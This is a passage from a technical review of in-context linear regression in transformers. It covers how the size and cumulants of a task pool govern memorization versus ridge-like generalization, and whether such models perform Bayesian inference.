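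To test the third phase, they trained random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained output layer. With $D=4$, $K=5$ and 8 tasks, the error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's between $10^5$ and $10^6$ prompts. It reached its minimum once the network had learned the degree-three term, and started to rise after about $10^7$ prompts, when the network began to learn the degree-five terms. A model can therefore generalize and later stop generalizing without learning features. With such short prompts, the degree-three term recovers only half of the weight vector, so the network at the minimum only roughly approximates ridge.

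Another network learned to solve new tasks in three dimensions from only four training tasks. Its pool had a mean of exactly zero and the identity as its covariance, which for four vectors in three dimensions means that they form a regular tetrahedron. One such pool is

$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1).$$

The prompts had 96 pairs, so the degree-three term recovers $96/100$ of the weight vector. After about a million prompts the network began to solve new tasks nearly as well as possible, and after nearly a billion it still had not memorized the four tasks. But the long prompts left little to gain from memorizing, and the researchers ran this experiment only once.

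They also varied the pool size from 1 to 1,024 with $D=8$ and $K=15$. On new tasks, the random-feature network followed dMMSE for pools of up to four tasks, then moved toward ridge as the pool grew to about 64. This resembles the 2023 transformer results, but the labels were much noisier. The signal was only as strong as the noise, which is equivalent to $\sigma^2=8$ with standard Gaussian inputs, compared with 0.25 in the 2023 work. By the information formula, a 15-pair prompt then carries only about five or six bits about its task, instead of nearly 22, so dMMSE itself comes close to ridge with a pool of around a hundred tasks. The researchers also stopped each run once its error on new tasks was close to the value predicted for the degree-three term. The sweep therefore shows how well that term does at each pool size, but not whether a network would have memorized the pool with more training.

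Other work also finds that attention is not essential. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention, learned in context about as well as transformers with the same compute budget. But *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that when such networks receive the prompt as one long vector, they improve with more training tasks but not with longer prompts, while transformers improve with both. Longer prompts also have a drawback in the kernel theory, where the number of training prompts needed for the degree-three term grows with $K^2$.

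### Transformers trained on pools with the same size and different cumulants

To test the theory on networks that learn their features, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer, width-256 transformers in the 2023 setting. They whitened each pool of 256 tasks, meaning they transformed it linearly to have a mean of exactly zero and identity covariance. The pools therefore differed only in their third and higher cumulants.

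For one pool, the researchers whitened 256 random Gaussian draws. For the others, they started with 128 vectors and added the negative of each, which makes all odd cumulants zero. They then adjusted the vectors numerically until the fourth cumulant, measured along 6,000 random directions, was either 30 percent of its starting value or zero. The table gives the size of each cumulant as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

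| Pool of 256 tasks | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | approaches ridge, then memorizes first |
| Reduced fourth cumulant | 0 | 2.4 | approaches ridge, then memorizes later |
| No fourth cumulant | 0 | at most 0.002 | stays close to ridge for the whole run |

The kernel theory predicts this order. With the odd cumulants removed, the first memorizing term has degree seven and is proportional to the fourth cumulant. If the fourth cumulant is also zero, the model has to learn terms of still higher degree before it can start to memorize.

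The experiment shows that the higher cumulants affect how soon a transformer memorizes a pool of a given size. It does not fully isolate the fourth cumulant, because the random pool also had a third cumulant and no opposite pairs, and the researchers also reduced the sixth cumulant of the adjusted pools. The models trained on 19 million prompts, about a seventh of the standard run of Raventós and colleagues, so removing the fourth cumulant may only have delayed memorization past the end of training. Turnbull and Simon expect the model to memorize that pool much later. Every finite pool has some nonzero higher cumulant, since only a Gaussian has none, so there is always something left to memorize.

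### Does the number of tasks matter?

Turnbull and Simon claim that generalization depends on how closely a pool resembles a Gaussian, not on its size. This is hard to test on randomly drawn pools because larger ones also tend to be closer to Gaussian, with each entry of the higher cumulants typically shrinking as $1/\sqrt M$. By this scaling, a random pool would need about 1,300 tasks to have a fourth cumulant as small as that of the reduced pool of 256. If the fourth cumulant alone determined when memorization starts, transformers should start memorizing both pools at about the same time. Turnbull and Simon did not make this comparison. They varied the cumulants at a fixed pool size but not the pool size at fixed cumulants, so they did not test whether the number of tasks has its own effect.

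The tetrahedron experiment conflicts with the claim that a pool's closeness to Gaussian determines whether a model generalizes. Its pool of four vectors is far from Gaussian, since the average product of the three coordinates is 1, compared with 0 for a standard Gaussian. The network generalized because it had learned the pool's covariance but had not trained long enough to learn the third cumulant. How Gaussian a pool is affects how long a model can train before the higher cumulants start to matter, and that time also depends on the model and the prompt length.

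The same reasoning may explain the task diversity threshold. A model can keep improving its approximation to ridge while the pool's higher cumulants are still too small for it to learn. More data would then bring the model closer to ridge for large pools and further from it for small ones, as Raventós and colleagues observed. But in the kernel theory the model eventually memorizes every finite pool, so the threshold would move to larger pools with more data. The theory does not predict where a transformer's threshold lies.

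### Transformers match ridge more closely than degree three allows

After 16 pairs in the 2023 setting, the degree-three predictor has an expected squared error of about 3.2 on new tasks, compared with about 0.5 for ridge. Adding the degree-five correction lowers the error only to about 1.7. When $K$ is twice $D$, each further correction roughly halves the missing part of the weight vector. A polynomial would need terms up to about degree 11 to come within 0.2 of ridge's error.

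The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on large pools matched ridge much better than a degree-three predictor could. If these transformers had learned terms strictly in order of degree, they would have started to learn the third cumulant at degree five and the fourth at degree seven, long before they matched ridge this well. The effect of such terms could have gone unnoticed, because these cumulants are small in a pool of $2^{15}$ tasks. But Turnbull and Simon's own transformers also approached ridge before they memorized pools of 256 tasks, in which the higher cumulants are much larger.

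The order in which transformers learn terms therefore seems to depend more on the cumulants involved than on the degree. They learn ridge's higher-degree corrections, which depend only on the pool's covariance, before terms of similar degree that depend on its third or fourth cumulant. Turnbull and Simon similarly conjecture that when a pool has little skewness, networks that learn features may learn the degree-five correction earlier than a kernel would. One possible reason is that a deep network can produce all the corrections by repeating a gradient step in successive layers, whereas a kernel with fixed features has to learn each one separately.

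*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also found a difference between models with fixed and learned features. It trained both kinds on 1.2 million prompts in 24 dimensions, with pools of 24 to 192 tasks. For both, larger pools narrowed the gap between the errors on pool tasks and new tasks. As the pool grew, the fixed-feature kernel model did better on new tasks but worse on pool tasks, while the feature-learning model mainly improved on new tasks. Results for fixed features may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy on pool tasks a model must give up to generalize.

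If a memorizing transformer contains ridge as its simpler part, removing the rest should restore some of its ability to solve new tasks. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) tested a related idea on a three-layer transformer that had first generalized and then memorized a small pool. The experiment kept only the weight directions that most affect the model's predictions. In an attention layer, this worsened performance on both pool tasks and new tasks. Elsewhere in the network, it worsened performance on pool tasks but improved it on new tasks, closing about half the gap to the model's best performance earlier in training. This supports the idea that a memorizing network retains part of its general solution, but directions in the weights need not correspond to terms of the polynomial.

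The theory also relies on Gaussian inputs, whose average products have simple formulas, and Turnbull and Simon did not study nonlinear tasks. They derived the components by assuming that each degree has much smaller eigenvalues than the one below it, and they checked the result numerically but did not prove it in general. The formulas for the higher-degree coefficients are most accurate when $K$ is much larger than $D$, but in the 2023 experiments $K$ was only about twice $D$.

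### Do the loss-complexity accounts predict the effect of cumulants?

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula depends on the pool only through the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE and the difference between their compressed file sizes. Neither explains why a transformer would take longer to memorize a pool with a smaller fourth cumulant.

Ridge's loss on pool tasks depends only on the pool's second-moment matrix, because ridge's estimate is linear in the labels. Ridge therefore has exactly the same loss on all three whitened pools, and dMMSE's loss differs only slightly among them. File size should, if anything, make the symmetric pools easier to memorize. If their tables were half as long and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5, the formula would predict a switch to memorizing in about half as many steps, but the transformers took longer.

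The local learning coefficient might be higher for networks that memorize the symmetric pools, which would explain the delay, but Carroll and colleagues measured it only for pools of random draws.

Both accounts compare only ridge and dMMSE, but the polynomial expansion contains many solutions between them. With a random pool, a model that behaves like ridge can lower its training loss by learning a little about the third and fourth cumulants, and then continue to higher ones. If the pool lacks those two cumulants, this first step gains nothing, even though dMMSE's loss is almost unchanged. A trade-off between loss and complexity could include this effect if it treated each intermediate solution as a candidate. Kernel regression already contains such a trade-off, because it needs more training prompts to learn components with smaller eigenvalues.

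The accounts also differ about models that end training between ridge and dMMSE, such as those that Carroll and colleagues trained on 182 and 256 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues describe such a model as a weighted average of the complete ridge and dMMSE predictors. If it had instead learned a truncated dMMSE, its predictions would depend on the pool's lower cumulants and hardly at all on the exact positions of the pool's vectors. The weighted average closely fitted Wurgaft and colleagues' regression transformers, but Turnbull and Simon did not fit a truncated dMMSE to a transformer's predictions, so it is unclear which description is more accurate.

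## Is a ridge-like model still doing Bayesian inference?

In 2021, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model learns a prior over the tasks in its training data, and that the examples in a prompt shift probability toward the tasks that fit them. They studied synthetic text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on an unseen state. According to Panwar and colleagues, the error of in-context learning approached the Bayes-optimal error as the number of examples went to infinity.

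A model whose prior covers only the training tasks should do badly on tasks unlike any of them. Raventós and colleagues saw this in models trained on small pools but not in those trained on large ones. They put "non-Bayesian" in the title of their 2023 paper, and specify in the text that models trained on large pools are non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". Wurgaft and colleagues object to the label because ridge is Bayes-optimal for the distribution that produced the pool. They add that a learner with a prior for simple predictors can be right to choose ridge even though dMMSE has a lower training loss, and they ask "under what assumptions" in-context learning is Bayesian.

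This dispute is partly about words, since both groups agree that ridge-like models do not match the posterior mean for their own training distribution. Three questions remain, and they can have different answers: whether the model's predictions are a posterior mean under some prior, whether that prior is the training distribution, and whether training itself resembles Bayesian updating.

### Not every predictor is a posterior mean

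The label "Bayesian" is meaningful because many predictors fail a simple test that every posterior mean passes. As a prompt gets longer, a posterior mean converges to the task closest to the true one among those the prior allows. If it converges to some task $v$, the prior must allow $v$, so the posterior mean must also converge to $v$ when $v$ is the true task.

An equal blend of ridge and dMMSE fails this test. Suppose the pool has slopes $-1$, 0.5 and 2, as before. On long prompts from a task with slope 1.2, ridge converges to 1.2 and dMMSE to 0.5, so the blend converges to 0.85. On long prompts from a task with slope 0.85, the blend converges to 0.675. No prior over slopes gives both results. The weighted average that Wurgaft and colleagues fit to transformers therefore applies Bayesian inference to the choice of predictor, but it is not itself a posterior mean over tasks. The single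 gradient step of linear attention also fails, because with the step size of 0.62 that suits 15 examples, it converges to 62 percent of the true weight vector on every task.

Panwar and colleagues made a more demanding test of whether transformers compute posterior means. In ten dimensions, they set the first weight to either 3 or $-3$ with equal probability and drew the other nine from a standard Gaussian. The labels had no noise, and every sequence had a new task. They collected a transformer's predictions on 20 test inputs after the same prompt and solved for the weight vector it was using.

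Ridge would do poorly here, even with a penalty adjusted to the variance of each weight. Suppose the first example has a first input of 1, other inputs with a typical squared length of 9, and a label of 3. The odds that the first weight is 3 rather than $-3$ are then $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, and its posterior mean is 2.28. The adjusted ridge estimate is 1.5. The transformer's weights were almost identical to the posterior mean at every prompt length.

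The same group trained transformers on functions made of sines and cosines with up to ten frequencies. The models preferred low frequencies in fitting a prompt when those frequencies dominated the training data, but showed no such preference when training represented all frequencies equally. The preference therefore came from the data and not from a general tendency of transformers toward smooth functions.

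In these experiments the supply of tasks was unlimited, so the training distribution was the same as the distribution that generated the tasks. The experiments show that a transformer can learn a posterior mean for a complicated prior, but they don't show which prior it uses when the two distributions differ.

### The pool drawn from a Laplace distribution

We cannot fully determine which prior a ridge-like model uses by training it on a pool of Gaussian tasks. Ridge is optimal for the Gaussian the pool was drawn from, but it is also the best predictor that is linear in the labels for any task distribution with the same mean and covariance. So a network that had learned only the pool's covariance would look as if it had recovered the Gaussian.

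In one experiment, Raventós and colleagues changed the prior by drawing every entry of every pool vector from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They trained their main model on pools of different sizes. To approximate the best predictor on new tasks, they trained another transformer for 500,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences, with a new Laplace task for each sequence.

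The threshold again lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above it, more training data from the same pool improved performance on new Laplace tasks, and the models approached the one trained on unlimited tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that above the threshold, transformers learn the optimal estimator for the distribution behind the pool, whether it is Gaussian or Laplace.

The experiment does show that the threshold is not peculiar to Gaussian pools. But it is weak evidence that the models recovered the Laplace distribution, because ridge is also nearly optimal for Laplace tasks. We can put a limit on the difference. For a given set of inputs, let $v_k$ be ridge's expected squared error on prediction $k$, including the noise, with its penalty matched to the variance of the Laplace tasks. Let $e_k$ be the part of that error that the Laplace posterior mean would avoid. Then

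$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e_k}{v_k}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{Laplace}\,\|\,\text{Gaussian}) = 2\times 8\times 0.072\approx 1.16.$$

The right-hand side contains the KL divergence between the two priors, which is 0.072 per weight when their variances are equal. A forecaster who uses the wrong prior loses at most this divergence in log-likelihood over the whole sequence, and an excess squared error of $e_k$ lowers the log-likelihood by at least $e_k/2v_k$. Over 16 predictions, ridge's excess error averages at most 7 percent of its own loss. A transformer that had learned only linear shrinkage could therefore come very close to the Laplace baseline. That baseline is itself a trained transformer and might have learned something close to ridge. Raventós and colleagues did not compare the Laplace models with ridge.

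Tasks with unusually large weights would better distinguish a Gaussian prior from a Laplace prior, because the Gaussian shrinks an estimate by a fixed proportion, while the Laplace shrinks a large estimate by a nearly fixed amount. In one dimension, with unit-variance priors, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and a single example with input 1 and label 5, the ridge estimate is 4.0 and the Laplace estimate is about 4.65.

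Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ran a test of this kind with Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. They trained transformers on regression tasks from distributions with 3, 5, 10 and infinitely many degrees of freedom (the last is the Gaussian), all with the same variance. They then tested the models on tasks from a Gaussian whose mean they shifted away from zero.

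With unlimited training tasks, the models trained on lighter tails did best when the shift was small, and those trained on heavier tails did best when it was large. Linear shrinkage based on the covariance would have given the same results for all four distributions, so these transformers had learned something about the tails. With few training tasks, the heavier-tailed distributions lost their advantage. This suggests that, because few tasks come from the tails, a model needs a large pool to learn more than the covariance of the task distribution.

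Azizian and Hasan derive the advantage of heavy tails for an ideal Bayesian predictor. After $n$ examples from a task $w$, their bound on the predictor's error has a leading term proportional to $\log(1/p(w))/n$, where $p$ is the prior density. Far from the centre of the prior, $\log(1/p(w))$ grows with the square of the distance if the prior is Gaussian, but only with the logarithm of the distance if it is a Student-t distribution.

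They also bound the difference between a model's loss on new tasks and its training loss, and suggest that a model becomes ridge-like when this difference is small. But the bound cannot explain ridge-like behaviour where dMMSE does badly on new tasks. If a network can represent dMMSE, the model with the lowest training loss has a large difference in that case, so a valid bound must be at least as large. To explain ridge-like models, the argument would also have to show why training does not reach dMMSE.

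Turnbull and Simon analysed pools drawn from a Gaussian, where any nonzero cumulant above the second is due to chance. In a Laplace pool with unit variance, each weight has a true fourth cumulant of 3, and chance deviations are small by comparison if the pool is large. Their theory therefore implies that a model that learned the covariance first and the fourth cumulant later should keep improving on new Laplace tasks after it had matched ridge. A pool drawn from Panwar and colleagues' two-valued prior would test this more sharply, because linear shrinkage does much worse there.

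### Sampling the prior from a trained model

Aswadi and colleagues try to recover a model's prior directly. They point out that two posteriors can have the same mean and still differ. In their two-dimensional example, the prompt contains one pair, with input $(1,1)$ and label 1. A Gaussian prior and a prior that favours weights near zero both give a posterior mean of $(0.5, 0.5)$. For the new input $(1,-1)$, both give an average prediction of zero, but the distribution of predicted labels has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other.

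Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, makes the model generate its own data:

1. Train a transformer to give probabilities for 256 ranges of label values instead of a single predicted number.
2. Draw a random input, sample a label from the model's probabilities, and add the pair to the prompt. Repeat until the sequence has 56 generated pairs.
3. Fit a weight vector to the completed sequence by least squares. This is one sample from the model's implied prior.
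4. Repeat the process 3,000 times. To sample the posterior for a real prompt, start from that prompt and generate 100 continuations.

This works because a Bayesian predictor that samples labels one at a time produces a sequence with the same distribution as if it had first drawn a task from the prior and then generated all the labels from it. The first labels are uncertain because many tasks are possible, but each sampled label narrows the possibilities for the next.

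For regression, Aswadi and colleagues used $D=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$ and trained a two-layer model on each pool size from 1 to $2^{16}$ tasks. Each model saw about 38 million sequences of 64 pairs. For the model trained on eight tasks, samples from the implied prior clustered around the pool vectors. After eight pairs from a pool task, samples from the posterior closely matched the memorizing posterior. For small pools, the training distribution seems to be the model's prior.

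As the pool grew, the implied posterior moved away from the memorizing posterior and toward the ridge posterior, for prompts from both pool tasks and new tasks. With a pool of 32 tasks, it first approached the ridge posterior during training and later moved toward the memorizing one. The task diversity effect and transient ridge therefore appear in the spread of the sampled tasks as well as in average predictions.

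The implied prior is less informative for large pools. With only 3,000 samples, a pool of $2^{16}$ vectors looks much like a Gaussian, and Aswadi and colleagues, who compared whole distributions, found the distances to the two priors hard to tell apart. Measuring how far each sample lies from its nearest pool vector might work better. If a model sampled tasks from a pool of $2^{14}$ vectors, the least-squares fit would typically be at a squared distance of about 0.04 from the sampled vector, whereas a vector drawn from the Gaussian is typically at a squared distance of about 1 from the nearest pool vector.

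Another difficulty is that, on prompts from new tasks, samples from the model trained on eight tasks matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the ridge posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the model follows neither posterior on such prompts or the sampling method is invalid for it. The method requires, roughly, that the model's predictions converge as it extends a prompt with its own samples. A perfect Bayesian predictor meets this condition, but a trained transformer may not, and the available tests need too many samples to be practical. When the samples do match a known posterior, the match is evidence that the method worked.

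The model could plausibly follow neither posterior. By a rough estimate, eight labels from a typical new task are about $e^{100}$ times less likely under the nearest of eight pool vectors than under the true task. Training almost never produces such a prompt, so it barely constrains the model's response to one.

The study trained one model per pool size, with a single random seed. Its models also differ from the 2023 models in their output and in their attention pattern, which lets each position use only itself and earlier complete pairs. The results therefore do not directly show what prior the 2023 models had.

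### Choosing a predictor during training

Wurgaft and colleagues also call training Bayesian, because in their hierarchical model it updates the probabilities of dMMSE and ridge. They take this approach from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under limited resources.

With only two candidate predictors, we can choose prior odds that give any weight between 0 and 1 at a single pool size and training step. The claim that training is Bayesian is substantive because the same three fitted parameters hold across many pool sizes and steps.

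Some features of training still do not fit Bayes' rule. An exact Bayesian learner gives every independent training sequence full weight, but the formula gives later sequences less. A posterior also depends only on the prior and the data, but Wurgaft and colleagues' models moved closer to dMMSE in some runs when only the learning rate schedule changed. The researchers acknowledge this departure and cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one assumes a preference for simplicity and slow use of the evidence.

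These two assumptions have to explain a lot. An ideal learner would soon notice the same weight vectors recurring, which would never happen under a continuous distribution, and would start learning the pool.

Turnbull and Simon explain ridge-like behavior without assuming that the network chooses a prior. In their account, the model has not yet learned the task pool's higher cumulants. Its predictions match those of a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior, although training never compared different priors.

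The two accounts also differ on which Gaussian this is. Wurgaft and colleagues' generalizing predictor uses the distribution that produced the pool, which the network never observes directly. In Turnbull and Simon's account, the network learns the mean and covariance of the pool itself. The two Gaussians are almost identical for a pool of $2^{15}$ tasks, but for a pool of 64 they give different predictions on short prompts. Comparing a transformer in its ridge-like phase with both versions of ridge would show which one it had learned.
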